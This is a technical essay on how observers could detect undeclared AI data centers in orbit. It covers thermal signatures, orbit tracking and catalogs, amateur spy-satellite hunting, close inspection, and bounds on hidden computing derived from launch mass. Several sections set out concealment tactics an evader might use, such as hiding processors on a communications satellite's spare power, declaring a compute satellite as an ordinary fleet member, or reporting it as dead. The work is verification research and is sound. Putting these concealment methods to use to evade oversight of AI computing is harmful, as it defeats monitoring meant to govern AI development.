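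Demars and colleagues simulated a shoebox-sized satellite with its electronics either off or using 3 watts. In low orbit, turning the electronics on warmed the solar panels by up to 10 °C, but raised the satellite's infrared signal toward Earth by only 0.25 watts per square meter per steradian. A 300 K blackbody emits nearly 200 times that between 8 and 13 microns. Most of the satellite's signal came from reflections off shiny metal, which emits poorly. A data center could not mask its heat with such a surface, because its radiators have to emit well.

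The two groups disagree about whether a load cools the panels or warms them. Geometry explains part of the disagreement. Catsamas and colleagues put the panels on wings with no thermal connection to the body, while the shoebox has its panels mounted on its sides, where the electronics heat them. The shoebox model may also fail to conserve energy. It gives the panels a solar absorptivity of 0.63, which already excludes the sunlight converted to electricity. If the software uses the same figure when no current flows, the idle satellite's panels take in less heat than real ones would, and much of the simulated warming is an artifact.

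Demars and colleagues call the underlying problem ill-posed, meaning that different satellites could produce the same measurements. They propose simulating candidate satellites in detail and comparing each simulation with the data. This approach can rule out only designs that somebody has thought to simulate.

### Mass and communications

Sunlight pushes a light decoy farther off course than a heavy facility, so the drift of an object's orbit reveals its ratio of area to mass, which its heat does not. Astronomers already study debris near GEO with very high ratios. *Further analysis of infrared spectrophotometric observations of high area to mass ratio* says this debris may be insulation shed by dead satellites. Sunlight disturbs these objects so much that predictions of their paths fail after about a week.

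Observers can find the area separately by combining thermal and visible measurements, as in *Time-Resolved Infrared Spectrophotometric Observations of High Area to Mass Ratio (HAMR) Objects*. Visible brightness depends on area times reflectivity, while infrared brightness depends on temperature and on area times emissivity. A passive object's temperature depends on how much sunlight its surface absorbs and how well it emits heat. Together, these relations can give the area, and dividing the area by the area-to-mass ratio gives the mass. If an object moves power internally, its temperatures also depend on that transfer, which adds another unknown.

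AI1 would have a mass of about 2.1 tons and 600 to 800 square meters of array, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 square meters per kilogram. That is around ten times the ratio of a typical communications satellite. The ratio would distinguish AI1 from a conventional satellite and from a foil decoy, which might have 100 square meters per kilogram, but not from any other lightweight structure built mainly of solar panels.

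A computer that serves customers must also communicate, but it may have little to send. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* describes a 16-megawatt satellite that would hold nearly 8,000 conversations at once, producing 553 tokens (word fragments) per second in each. At about four bytes per token, the text would total about 140 megabits per second, which a home internet connection could carry. Images and video would need more. A laser beam between satellites may be only tens of meters wide after 1,000 km, so an eavesdropper would have to fly almost exactly into it. Radio silence from an object that uses megawatts would be a clue that it is a computer, since a relay or radar satellite of that power would be conspicuous to any receiver in its beam.

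### A communications satellite with spare computing power

Suppose a geosynchronous communications satellite has 15 kilowatts of electricity and uses 10 for its transmitters, which emit 6 as radio and 4 as heat. If the operator switched off the transmitters and used the 10 kilowatts to run processors, the radiators would have to shed 6 more kilowatts of heat and the customers would lose their signal, both of which would be noticeable.

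A careful operator would run the processors only on spare power, which new satellites usually have because engineers oversize the solar arrays to allow for aging. One kilowatt of hidden computing would change the power flow by about 7 percent, which is at the limit of what Catsamas and colleagues could detect in simulation. Even an observer who detected the change could not rule out a heater as the cause.

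Comparing similar satellites would help somewhat. Skinner, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Utilization of BROADBAND ARRAY SPECTROGRAPH SYSTEM (BASS) THERMAL IR OBSERVATIONS*, note that a handful of manufacturers built the frames of the roughly 400 active geosynchronous satellites, and that satellites with the same type of frame have similar surfaces and so similar thermal signatures. A satellite that is unusually warm for its frame type would deserve attention. But operators fit different equipment to the same frame, so some variation in warmth would not indicate a computer.

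A satellite disguised this way could hide more computing in low orbit. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* estimates that the solar arrays of SpaceX's next communications satellite, Starlink V3, will produce about 60 kilowatts, half the average computing power SpaceX listed for AI1 in August. An outsider would need the operator's records or a close inspection by another satellite to learn how much of Starlink V3's power went to processors, and even photographs might not show what was inside.

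### A solar power satellite

A satellite that collects solar energy and beams it elsewhere needs the same large arrays as a data center, and its panels run equally cool under load. But a computer gives off almost all the solar energy it absorbs as heat, while the satellite gives off less because some of the energy leaves in the beam. In the table above, the beam carries away 238 watts per square meter of array, so the infrared total is 19 percent below the absorbed sunlight.

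To use this difference, an observer would have to know both the absorbed sunlight and the emitted heat to within several percent. Flat panels emit unevenly and their coatings darken with age, so the observer would need measurements from many directions over a long period. The beam is easier to find if it comes to the ground, because a microwave beam from GEO needs a receiving station several kilometers across, even with a transmitting antenna a kilometer wide.

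If the beam goes to another spacecraft, there is no such station. The receiving spacecraft could use the beam to run a computer and emit more heat than it absorbs from the Sun, which an observer might take for evidence of a reactor.

### The panel that merges cells, chips and radiator

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference*, by three researchers at the University of Austin, describes a design that combines solar cells, chips and radiator in a single panel, so an observer has no separate radiator to find. Each panel is about 1.7 meters square and 6.4 millimeters thick and supplies 1 kilowatt to its chips. A thin vacuum gap separates the solar cells on the sunward face from the chips. The chips sit on a vapor chamber, the back of which is the radiator. The chamber is a sealed flat vessel in which water evaporates at the hot chips, condenses across the rest of the panel and returns through a wick.

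Spreading the chips out keeps them near 40 °C, compared with the paper's figure of 85 to 90 °C for chips with conventional liquid cooling. But it requires a radiator as large as the whole solar array, while a separate two-sided radiator would need 27 to 41 percent of that area. The complete satellite would weigh about 149 tons and have some 16,600 panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 km long, rolled up to fit in one Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. The panels, with their chips and radiators, would weigh 3.15 kilograms per square meter, about half as much as the space station's newest solar arrays. Nobody has built one, and the estimates assume custom versions of nearly every component. A startup, Sophia Space, is developing tiles on the same principle.

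When the satellite is working, its sunward face would be at about 339 K and its shaded face at 308 K. These are almost exactly the temperatures of the ordinary panel in the example when idle and under load, respectively. An observer on the sunward side could therefore mistake the satellite for an idle solar array, and one on the shaded side could mistake it for an array powering something else. Only an observer who measured both faces would notice the 31 K difference, which a thin conventional panel could not sustain.

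The same insulation would make it easy to see when the chips stopped. If heat leaks between the faces in proportion to their temperature difference, switching off the chips would warm the front to about 359 K and cool the back to about 266 K. The shaded face would lose half its brightness at 10 microns, while the satellite's total heat stayed the same.

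## Tracking and cataloging objects in Earth orbit

An observer who wants to measure both faces of a satellite must first know where the satellite will be. Militaries, space agencies and companies keep catalogs of objects in orbit, with the data needed to predict their positions. In low Earth orbit, their sensors detect objects far smaller than any satellite that could run a kilowatt of processors. But a few hundred classified objects have no official public orbit, trackers can lose a satellite after it maneuvers, and few sensors cover the space between GEO and the Moon.

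### From detection to a catalog entry

According to SpaceNexus' *Orbital Debris Tracking*, a radar echo gives a satellite's distance, direction, speed toward or away from the radar, and radar cross-section, which depends on the satellite's size and how well it reflects radio waves. A telescope records only direction and brightness, so its operators usually need at least three sightings to work out the satellite's orbit.

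An orbit has six unknowns, three for position and three for velocity. Analysts look for the six values that best reproduce the measurements, allowing for air drag, the Earth's bulge and the pull of the Sun and Moon. One radar pass gives a rough orbit, and later passes refine it.

Small errors grow quickly along the satellite's path. The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth is proportional to a^(3/2), where a is the orbit's radius, so an error Δa in the radius changes that time by a fraction 1.5Δa/a. After one circuit, of length 2πa, the satellite is ahead of or behind its predicted place by

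2πa × 1.5Δa/a = 3πΔa

At an altitude of 550 km, a 100-meter error in a satellite's estimated orbital radius puts its predicted position nearly 1 km off after one orbit and about 14 km off after a day. Trackers therefore have to keep measuring objects they have already cataloged.

Software compares each new measurement with the predicted positions of everything in the catalog. If one prediction fits, the measurement updates that object's orbit. If none fits, analysts give the object a temporary number, and a permanent one once further passes confirm its orbit. They must then trace it to a launch to identify it. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) calls objects that analysts cannot trace "unidentified" in its annual space environment report. It also notes that some objects never stay in a catalog for long because they move too unpredictably for analysts to link one sighting to the next.

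A satellite also departs from its predicted path when it fires its engine. At 550 km, a burn that adds 1 meter per second raises the average height of the orbit by about 1.8 km, and a day later the satellite is about 260 km behind its predicted position. It still follows nearly the same track, about 34 seconds late, so a sensor pointed at that track will detect it.

A burn of 100 meters per second could put a satellite almost anywhere around its orbit within a few days. Changing the orbital plane takes much more fuel, because each degree requires a velocity change of about 130 meters per second, so trackers who have lost a satellite search its old plane first. The search gets harder with time because the Earth's bulge slowly turns every orbital plane, at a rate that depends on altitude. Tracking also reveals little about why a satellite moved. ESA points out that a burn to avoid a collision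 can look the same as routine orbit keeping.

### Radars, telescopes and the sizes they reach

The US military's Space Surveillance Network combines radars and telescopes around the world. Its most sensitive search radar is Space Fence, on Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which entered service in March 2020. According to *Space Fence*, a page by its maker, Lockheed Martin, the radar finds objects, mainly in LEO, without advance information about their positions. SpaceNews reports that it can also separate closely spaced objects, which would help with tight formations like Google's Suncatcher.

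Claims about the smallest object Space Fence can detect vary. The U.S. Space Force's *USSF announces initial operational capability and operational acceptance of Space Fence* compares it to a marble, while Orbital Radar's *Space Fence Explained* (2026) gives roughly 5 centimeters. The radar's wavelength is around 10 centimeters, and echoes weaken quickly for objects much smaller than that, with each halving in size cutting the echo to 1/64.

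OrbVeil's *Space Debris by the Numbers* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb for the smallest objects that tracking networks can catalog, about 10 centimeters in LEO and 1 meter in GEO. Even Google's small test satellite is larger than both.

Objects in GEO are harder to track with radar because the signal spreads out on the way to the satellite and again on the way back. The echo therefore weakens with the fourth power of distance, and at 36,000 km it is about 1.7 million times weaker than at 1,000 km. Reflected sunlight weakens only with the square of the distance, by a factor of about 1,300 over the same range, so trackers have relied mainly on telescopes for GEO.

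Telescopes need clear weather, and they work best on satellites in LEO for an hour or two after sunset and before sunrise, when the satellite is in sunlight and the ground is dark. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues, 2026) puts this window at 12.5 percent of the day for an observer in Sydney in June. Daytime observing raises it to about 54 percent.

Around full Moon, the group also tracked the International Space Station by moonlight alone, using a 0.6-meter telescope. They detected it 147 times, at a median magnitude of 12, and concluded that one site could track such a large object nearly around the clock at that time of the month. Their model predicts that SpaceX's and Starcloud's data centers would be detectable at midnight on up to 11 nights a month. This estimate is optimistic because it counts a signal only as strong as the noise as a detection.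 The group aimed the telescope using published orbits, so the method is better suited to tracking known satellites than to finding unknown ones.

The United States, Australia and Britain are building the Deep-Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC), which will watch GEO in daylight and through cloud from three sites spread around the globe. Its builders showed at the Australian site in August 2025 that several antennas could work together as one radar, and the Space Force approved that site for early use the following month, according to Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Deploys DARC Early for Space Domain Awareness*.

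The project is running late. *Deep-space radar hits key testing milestone* (Albon, 2025) reported that the first radar would be fully operational by 2027. Defense Daily's *Congressional Marks So Far Contain Full Funding For DARC, Despite Program Struggles* has since reported that the start planned for 2026 has slipped to 2027 or later. The Texas site, at Lake Kickapoo, still needs final planning approvals, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Finalizes Texas Site For Deep Space Radar*. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the Daily Telegraph, reported in October 2026 that Welsh authorities were resisting the British site.

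Other governments also track objects in orbit. European Union countries pool data from their sensors, including France's GRAVES radar. Russia's sensors include the Okno telescopes in Tajikistan, and ESA draws on a Russian catalog maintained by the Vimpel corporation and the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics. China has its own radars, telescopes and tracking ships but publishes no comparable catalog, so outsiders know less about what it can detect. LeoLabs, a Californian company, sells tracking data from its own radars on several continents. An operator trying to hide a satellite in LEO would have to evade all of these networks, some of which belong to rivals.

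### How many objects are in the catalogs

Official counts differ because they draw on different sensors and include different objects. The US figure below comes from a monthly British government summary, which ISS Tracker reposted as *How we protected the UK and space in February 2026* (2026). The others come from ESA's statistics page (2026), updated on November 2.

| What is counted | Date | Number |
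|---|---|---|
| Objects that surveillance networks regularly track (ESA) | November 2026 | About 47,360 |
| Satellites still in space (ESA) | November 2026 | About 19,610 |
| Satellites still working (ESA) | November 2026 | About 15,800 |
| Objects in the US Satellite Catalogue (ISS Tracker) | February 2026 | 33,165 |
| Model estimate of all objects over 10 cm (ESA) | February 2026 | 68,450 |

In its annual report for 2025, ESA (2025) put the number of tracked objects at about 40,000 and the number of active satellites at about 11,000. Its count of tracked objects is some 14,000 higher than the US figure. Nine months of launches explain part of the difference, and the Russian data that ESA uses probably explain much of the rest. Both counts are rising, and the US catalog gained almost 3,000 objects between March 2025 and February 2026.

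ESA's estimate, based on statistical models of the debris population, implies that at least 21,000 objects larger than 10 centimeters are missing from the catalogs. Nearly all of them should be fragments, because the models describe debris. The estimate is not evidence for or against hidden satellites.

### Classified satellites and amateur trackers

During the Cold War, governments stopped announcing the orbits of certain classified satellites, and amateurs began working them out, according to Popular Science's *Meet the amateur astronomers who track secretive spy satellites for fun*. Both practices continue. USA 522, an American satellite launched in April 2025, has an official catalog number, but its orbit on the public tracking site N2YO (*USA 522*) comes from the hobbyist Mike McCants. That orbit has an altitude of about 1,100 km.

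*The Amateur Astronomers Who Hunt Spy Satellites* (Oberhaus and Mele, 2019) describes how amateurs find these satellites. Before a launch, authorities warn ships and aircraft away from zones where rocket parts may fall, and observers use the positions of those zones to work out the rocket's direction. They estimate where the satellite will go next from past launches of the same type, then wait near the predicted track with binoculars and a stopwatch.

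When a satellite passes between two known stars, ideally about half a degree apart, an amateur observer records the time and estimates where it crossed the line between them. A timing error of a tenth of a second corresponds to about 750 meters along the orbit. Software fits an orbit to several sightings, and observers in other countries refine that orbit. By 2019 amateurs were following more than 360 satellites, rocket bodies and pieces of debris in secret orbits.

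The orbits amateurs calculate can be precise enough to predict close encounters. In 2017 an article in The Space Review predicted that USA 276, a classified American satellite, would pass near the International Space Station around June 3 and 4 if it did not maneuver. Amateurs do lose satellites, sometimes for long periods. Maley (2022), in *Observing Man-Made Spacecraft*, reproduces a June 2016 message announcing that he had found USA 186 again the night before.

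Ted Molczan, who coordinated much of this work from Toronto, argues that any national intelligence agency could easily do what he and his colleagues do. That seems right for ordinary satellites, and it also applies to orbiting data centers, because a satellite near magnitude 6 is easy to see with binoculars. Leaving such a satellite out of the public catalog would hide its owner's account of it, but observers could still determine its orbit.

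### Misty

Misty, an American spy satellite that reportedly had a reflective shield, is the main example of a satellite that is hard to track. The space shuttle Atlantis released the first one on March 1, 1990. According to Jeffrey Richelson's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (National Security Archive, 2004), CIA analysts had argued that Soviet radars and cameras were unlikely to track it. The program was so secret that its managers did not consult the Naval Research Laboratory, whose engineers had experience tracking satellites and might have disagreed.

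Four amateurs in Europe and Canada found the satellite anyway. They calculated that it orbited at roughly 800 km with an inclination of 65 degrees, and they watched it maneuver. Within weeks, US and Soviet sources reported that it had failed. Observers also noted an apparent explosion, which Richelson says may have been a deception or discarded hardware. A faked explosion would not have looked unusual, since ESA counts almost ten accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades. The satellite disappeared around November 1990. Ten years later, an observer studying military tracking data concluded that it had been about 70 km lower in May 1995.

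Accounts differ over how much the amateurs saw. According to an article reprinted in Thomson's *A Stealth Satellite Sourcebook* (2016), hobbyists in Scotland and France noticed an unknown satellite in November 1990, Molczan calculated a good chance that it was Misty, and it vanished about a week after the press reported the sighting. Oberhaus and Mele accept only the sightings on the night of the launch as confirmed. None of these accounts describes amateurs tracking the satellite continuously after 1990.

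The second Misty, launched in 1999, may have been better hidden. The US Air Force cataloged nine pieces of debris at or above its first orbit, and hobbyists followed several objects, some for years. They came to suspect that they were tracking a decoy, and Molczan said that nobody had seen anything that might be the satellite itself. The government canceled the program in June 2007, after the estimated cost of the next satellite had risen from about $5 billion to $9.5 billion. Arms Control Wonk's *Sayonara, Misty* (2007) remarked that the satellite had not been especially stealthy. Amateur observations support that judgment only for the first Misty. Russian military radar records are not public.

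Thomson also includes a patent from the same period for an inflatable cone that would deflect radar and light into space and suppress a satellite's infrared signature. Nobody outside the program knows whether Misty used anything like it.

A solar-powered computer would be much harder to hide in this way. Misty was reportedly similar in size to the Hubble Space Telescope, which runs on about 2 kilowatts, while AI1 would average about 80 times that. AI1's operator could insulate the lower face of each radiator and send the heat upward, but this would double the panel area. The solar array, which gave off 72 percent of the total heat in the example of the one-square-meter panel, must also face the Sun. Whenever the Sun is high above the satellite, the array's warm back faces the ground, and a shield would have to cover several hundred square meters of it.

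### Between GEO and the Moon

Tracking coverage decreases above GEO. A sphere around the Earth that reaches to the Moon has about 760 times the volume of one that reaches to GEO. At the Moon's distance, a satellite appears about 110 times fainter in reflected sunlight than it would at GEO, and its radar echo is about 13,000 times weaker. The Moon's glare also hides faint objects near it. Orbits are harder to predict because the Earth and Moon both pull strongly on the satellite. Its path may not repeat, and a small error in its measured speed can become a large error in position within weeks.

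A satellite like AI1 could well escape notice at the Moon's distance. If it is near magnitude 6 from 1,000 km, it would be about magnitude 14 at GEO and 19 at the Moon's distance. The asteroid survey ATLAS can just detect magnitude 19 objects if they barely move. An object orbiting at the Moon's distance would move about 16 arcseconds during a 30-second ATLAS exposure, which would smear its light into a streak and probably make it too faint to detect.

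A 1 GW facility's solar array would have about 4,000 times the area of AI1's, making it about nine magnitudes brighter. Even a small telescope could detect it, but an observer would still have to recognize that it was not an asteroid.

The United States has several programs to improve this coverage. The Space Force activated a squadron in 2022 to track objects beyond GEO. The Air Force Research Laboratory began the Oracle program to put surveillance telescopes in that region, where they can avoid the weather and view objects from other angles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded software that adds together many images along an object's possible paths, so that an object too faint to appear in any single image becomes visible in the sum.

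### Inspection at close range

A satellite that approaches another can photograph it in detail. A telescope with a 30-centimeter mirror can separate features about 2 meters apart at a distance of 1,000 km, and about 2 centimeters apart at 10 km.

The United States has used inspection satellites near GEO since 2014, under a program called GSSAP. They orbit slightly above or below the GEO satellites and drift past them one by one. By the 3πΔa formula, an inspector 50 km below GEO gains about 470 km a day on the satellites above it and passes the whole ring in about 19 months. An inspector can also maneuver to stay near one satellite.

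Russia and China have similar capabilities. Scientific American's *How Do We Prevent War in Space?* reports that in January 2020 an amateur noticed the Russian inspection satellite Cosmos 2542 staying 150 to 300 km from USA 245, an American spy satellite. USA 245 changed its orbit to get away, and Cosmos 2542 then maneuvered closer again. The amateur called the evidence circumstantial, but Cosmos 2542's maneuver is hard to explain as coincidence. In January 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of GEO.

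Satellites built to photograph the ground can also inspect objects in orbit. In December 2025 the American company Vantor used one, WorldView-3, to photograph a damaged Starlink satellite from 241 km away. The image had a resolution of about 12 centimeters, enough for SpaceX to see that the satellite was largely intact. The Australian company HEO sells such images.

A picture that sharp would show the dimensions of AI1's radiators and solar array. Those dimensions and the radiators' temperature would give a good estimate of how much heat the radiators shed. The picture might also show antennas, laser terminals or a camera, and so rule out some other purposes. But it probably would not show the processors inside.

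### One undeclared satellite among a million

SpaceX's licensed fleet would contain about 21 times as many objects as the networks track today. Its mass would be about 120 times that of everything now in Earth orbit, which ESA puts at 17,500 tonnes. Satellites 70 meters across would be easy to detect but hard to keep up with, because measuring each one just once a day would require nearly 12 measurements every second. SpaceX has promised to publish predicted positions and planned maneuvers, which would help greatly because trackers could check those predictions and concentrate on objects that fit none of them.

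An undeclared satellite is easier to spot when trackers can accurately predict where the declared ones will be. If the fleet were spread evenly through the licensed altitudes, each satellite would have about 320,000 cubic kilometers to itself. If trackers accepted any object within 1 km of a predicted position as the declared satellite, an undeclared one at a random position would pass about once in 76,000 tries. A 100-meter error in the orbital radius grows to a 14 km position error in a day. If trackers had to allow for that error, the undeclared satellite would pass about once in 28 tries. In either case, repeated measurements would soon expose it unless it stayed close to a declared satellite.

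An operator would do better to launch the satellite as a declared member of the fleet, with its own catalog number and published orbit. The catalog would then be correct, and only the satellite's stated purpose would be false. Inspectors would have to pick it out by its heat, appearance or behavior. In a fleet of a million, even a test that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of ordinary satellites would produce about 1,000 false suspects. At 100 close-up photographs a day, inspectors could examine the suspects in ten days, while photographing the whole fleet would take 27 years.

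An operator could also report a satellite as failed and keep it running. At 500 km this would be fairly easy to catch, because air drag pulls a dead satellite down within years, and any burn to hold its altitude would show up in tracking data. Near 1,000 km, a satellite can go for years without a burn, so inspectors would have to look for a radiator that stayed warm in the Earth's shadow.

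## Counting launches and the mass they carry

Every satellite reaches orbit on a rocket, and a launch is far easier to detect than most satellites are. Inspectors could therefore limit how much computing an operator might be hiding without finding any of it. Suppose that a facility needs at least m tonnes of hardware per gigawatt, and that M tonnes have gone into space without a convincing explanation. The hidden computing power is then at most

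P = M / m

The mass launched into space limits how much computing power operators can add there, and at today's launch rates that limit is tight. Rockets carried about 3,200 tonnes of payload in 2025. Even if all of it had been computers, it would have supported about a third of a gigawatt at the lowest mass per watt SpaceX has claimed. The limit rises as rockets carry more mass, and the method fails if operators put processors inside satellites declared for another purpose or build the hardware in space.

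### How observers detect a launch

Military early-warning satellites watch the Earth for the infrared light of rocket exhaust. The United States began launching its Defense Support Program satellites in 1970. Each spun once every ten seconds, sweeping its sensor across the Earth. In 1991 they detected Iraqi Scud missiles, whose engines produced about 130 kilonewtons of thrust. At liftoff, SpaceX's Falcon 9 produces nearly 60 times that thrust, and its Starship more than 500 times.

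Starship's jets carry about 120 GW. If only 1 percent of that leaves as infrared light, a satellite in GEO receives more than a million times the weakest flux that Hafemeister's Maui telescope could detect. The bright Earth behind the exhaust makes it harder to pick out. Early-warning sensors reduce this glare by observing near 2.7 and 4.3 microns, where water vapor and carbon dioxide in the air absorb light from the ground. The same gases in the exhaust are hot and emit strongly at those wavelengths. Cloud and dense air may hide a rocket for up to a minute after launch, but the climb to orbit takes eight or nine minutes.

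Rockets also produce infrasound, which is too low for people to hear and can travel thousands of kilometers. Sensor arrays built to monitor the nuclear test ban pick it up. Differences in arrival time across an array give the direction of the source, and two arrays can locate it. The sound takes two to three hours to travel 3,000 km, and winds in the upper atmosphere can bend it away from a station. Seismometers near a launch site record the ground shaking, but would be little help with a launch from a ship at sea.

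Most operators also warn aircraft and ships before a launch, and amateurs use those warnings to find spy satellites. An operator could skip the warnings and endanger aircraft, but the exhaust would still be visible from orbit. A government with early-warning satellites is therefore unlikely to miss an orbital launch. Outsiders can be less certain, because governments do not routinely publish what those satellites record.

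### Launches and mass in 2025

Launch counts agree closely. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* lists 329 attempts, 321 of which reached orbit or came very near it. SpaceX made 170 of the attempts. AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) gives a total of 324, which leaves out five Starship tests that SpaceX did not intend to reach orbit.

Estimates of mass agree less well than counts of launches. *Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, gives 3,194 tonnes of payload for 2025, a record total that averages about 10 tonnes per successful launch. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* estimates 2,700 tonnes. Aviation Week reports 2,921 tons for the United States, 338 for China and 67 for Russia. If those are metric tons, the three countries' total of 3,326 exceeds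 McDowell's figure for the whole world.

These estimates differ by about 600 tonnes, the mass of a 60 MW facility at SpaceX's lowest mass-to-power ratio. The difference probably comes from different assumptions about the masses of known satellites, since the launch counts are similar. Even so, an inspector relying only on public figures could not rule out a hidden facility of that size.

### Why estimates of tonnes per gigawatt differ

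SpaceX's application lists 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt. Musk called the 100-kilowatt figure "basic math" in a February 2026 update quoted by MeriTalk. For AI1, SpaceX lists 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14,300 tons per gigawatt.

Independent estimates are much higher. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, equates 1,095 Starship launches with about 4 GW, or roughly 270 launches per gigawatt. At 150 tonnes per launch, that is about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt. Turyshev calculates 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes per gigawatt. In his base case, the solar arrays, batteries and radiators make up 29,400 tonnes of the total.

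Solar arrays explain much of the gap between SpaceX's and Forethought's figures. Forethought starts from the arrays on Starlink V3 and assumes that the cells lose 8 percent of their output each year. To deliver full power after five years, an array must therefore be about 50 percent oversized at launch, which raises its mass to 17.6 kilograms per continuous kilowatt. At that ratio, an array for AI1's original average load of 120 kilowatts would weigh 2.1 tonnes, as much as the whole satellite. Forethought's lighter array, which nobody has flown, would weigh about 1 tonne.

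The processors leave little mass to spare either. Musk compared AI1's power use to that of a single Nvidia GB300 rack, according to TechSpot (2026). Such a rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, or two-thirds of AI1's implied mass, so SpaceX would have to remove much of the frame and other heavy parts. Forethought assumes engineers can cut server mass by 17 percent in its middle case and 54 percent in its most optimistic one.

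Radiators matter less, provided they perform much better than those on the International Space Station. Forethought assumes carbon-fiber panels that shed 175 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram, so a gigawatt would need 2,800 to 5,700 tonnes of panels. At the station's 13 watts per kilogram, the radiators alone would weigh about 77,000 tonnes.

SpaceX's 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt is therefore a target, and 41,000 is the better guide to how many launches an early facility would take. But mass accounting should assume the lightest design an evader could build, because assuming a heavier one would understate how much computing might be hidden. The single-panel satellite proposed at the University of Austin would weigh about 9,000 tonnes per gigawatt on paper, so 10,000 is a reasonable figure to use until someone flies lighter hardware.

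Sending a facility away from the Earth would require launching more mass. Leaving low orbit takes a velocity change of about 3.2 km per second. With an exhaust speed of 3.7 km per second, the rocket equation gives a ratio of starting mass to final mass of e^(3.2/3.7), or about 2.4. Each tonne delivered therefore needs 1.4 tonnes of propellant in orbit, as well as tanks and engines. Electric thrusters could cut the propellant to about a third of a tonne, but the trip would take months.

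### Forethought's cost model

The importance of these limits depends on how many rockets fly, which Forethought ties to price. Its model compares the five-year cost of 1 GW of computing on the ground and in orbit. Servers cost $25.6 billion in every case. The model spreads the other construction costs of a ground facility over 20 years, but writes off everything in orbit after five. Ground facilities cost between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion.

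| Launch price per kg | Reuse of Starship needed | What becomes competitive | Five-year cost of 1 GW in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | Booster only, about 10 flights | Solar power in orbit, against off-grid solar on the ground | $48.2 billion |
| $100 | Both stages, about 10 flights | The whole data center | $35.0 billion |
| $50 | Both stages, about 25 flights | Solar power in orbit, against any present source on the ground | $30.3 billion |

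Forethought puts today's launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram. Turyshev reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He finds that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the spacecraft must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone is at least 3.4 times that limit.

In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030. SpaceX has 18 of them in 2031, and each flies every six days, which gives the 1,095 launches and 4 GW. In the fast scenario, rapid reuse arrives by 2027 and at least 48 Starships fly about once a day in 2028. The growing fleet makes more than 10,000 launches that year, and up to 100 GW is working in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought expects orbital data centers to provide little of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks they could credibly account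 for most new capacity during the 2030s.

The fast scenario is hard to believe. It requires about 60 times as many launches as SpaceX attempted in 2025. The rocket it relies on had flown only 11 times by early 2026, and SpaceX had never recovered its upper stage for reuse. In the comments on the study's forum version, *Will we really put data centers in space?* (Forethought, Parrack and finm, 2026), a reader called David T objected that the scenario makes no allowance for development problems or even bad weather. He also thought it generous to assume that chips would fail no faster in orbit than on the ground.

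Another commenter, Denkenberger, found that the cooling formula understated how much of the Earth's infrared a radiator absorbs. Correcting it would cut the heat shed at 20 °C from 633 to 522 watts per square meter, so the radiators would need to be larger. Because radiators make up about 13 percent of the mass in Forethought's conservative case, this would add about 3 percent to the total mass and barely change the launch count.

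Regulation currently sets a much lower limit. According to Forethought, the Federal Aviation Administration's site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about 0.5 GW.

### How many launches an evader would need

The table gives the number of launches needed to hide a facility in low Earth orbit, assuming 150 tonnes per Starship and 17 tonnes per Falcon 9. It also compares the mass with McDowell's total for 2025.

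| Hidden facility | Tonnes per GW | Mass | Starship launches | Falcon 9 launches | Multiple of 2025 payload mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 10,000 | 1,000 t | 7 | 59 | 0.3 |
| 100 MW | 41,000 | 4,100 t | 27 | 240 | 1.3 |
| 1 GW | 10,000 | 10,000 t | 67 | 590 | 3.1 |
| 1 GW | 41,000 | 41,000 t | 270 | 2,400 | 13 |

Nobody could have hidden a 1 GW facility among the launches of 2025. Even with the lightest hardware and a working Starship, it would have taken 67 unexplained launches, about a fifth as many as the whole world made that year. A 100 MW facility is harder to rule out. On the same assumptions, it would take seven launches, which could be spread over several years at one or two a year, and governments already launch that many satellites with secret purposes.

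The limit is much stricter for countries without a rocket like Starship. Even the lightest kind of 100 MW facility would weigh about three times as much as everything China put into orbit in 2025. Forethought does not expect China's Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes, to fly before 2030.

An evader would also have to keep launching replacements. Forethought assumes that about 9 percent of the chips fail each year, as in a large cluster run by Meta. At that rate, 38 percent of the original computing capacity would be gone after five years. Replacing a 1 GW facility every five years would mean launching 2,000 to 8,200 tonnes a year, at least 60 percent of the total payload mass launched in 2025.

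### Growing traffic and sealed payloads

Cheap reusable rockets would make hidden launches much harder to notice. SpaceX told the FCC in March that Starship could eventually carry "millions of tons of mass per year to orbit." According to Space Connect, the company's application described flights as often as once an hour, each carrying about 200 tonnes. At that rate, about two days of launches could carry 1 GW of the lightest hardware. The 67 launches would make up 6 percent of Starship's traffic in 2031 in Forethought's slow scenario, and less than 1 percent in 2028 in its fast scenario.

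Errors in declared mass would grow in the same way. If inspectors can check a payload's mass only to within 5 percent, then at 3,200 tonnes a year an operator could conceal 160 tonnes of extra hardware, enough for 16 MW. At a million tonnes a year, the same error would allow 50,000 tonnes, or 5 GW.

Observers could estimate a payload's mass from the rocket's acceleration, which equals thrust divided by mass. The payload affects acceleration most near the end of the climb, when the tanks are almost empty. If an empty upper stage weighs 120 tonnes, the total is 270 tonnes with a 150-tonne payload and 195 tonnes with a 75-tonne payload. At the same thrust, the lighter rocket accelerates 38 percent faster. Observers would need to know the thrust accurately, but an operator can change it by throttling the engines.

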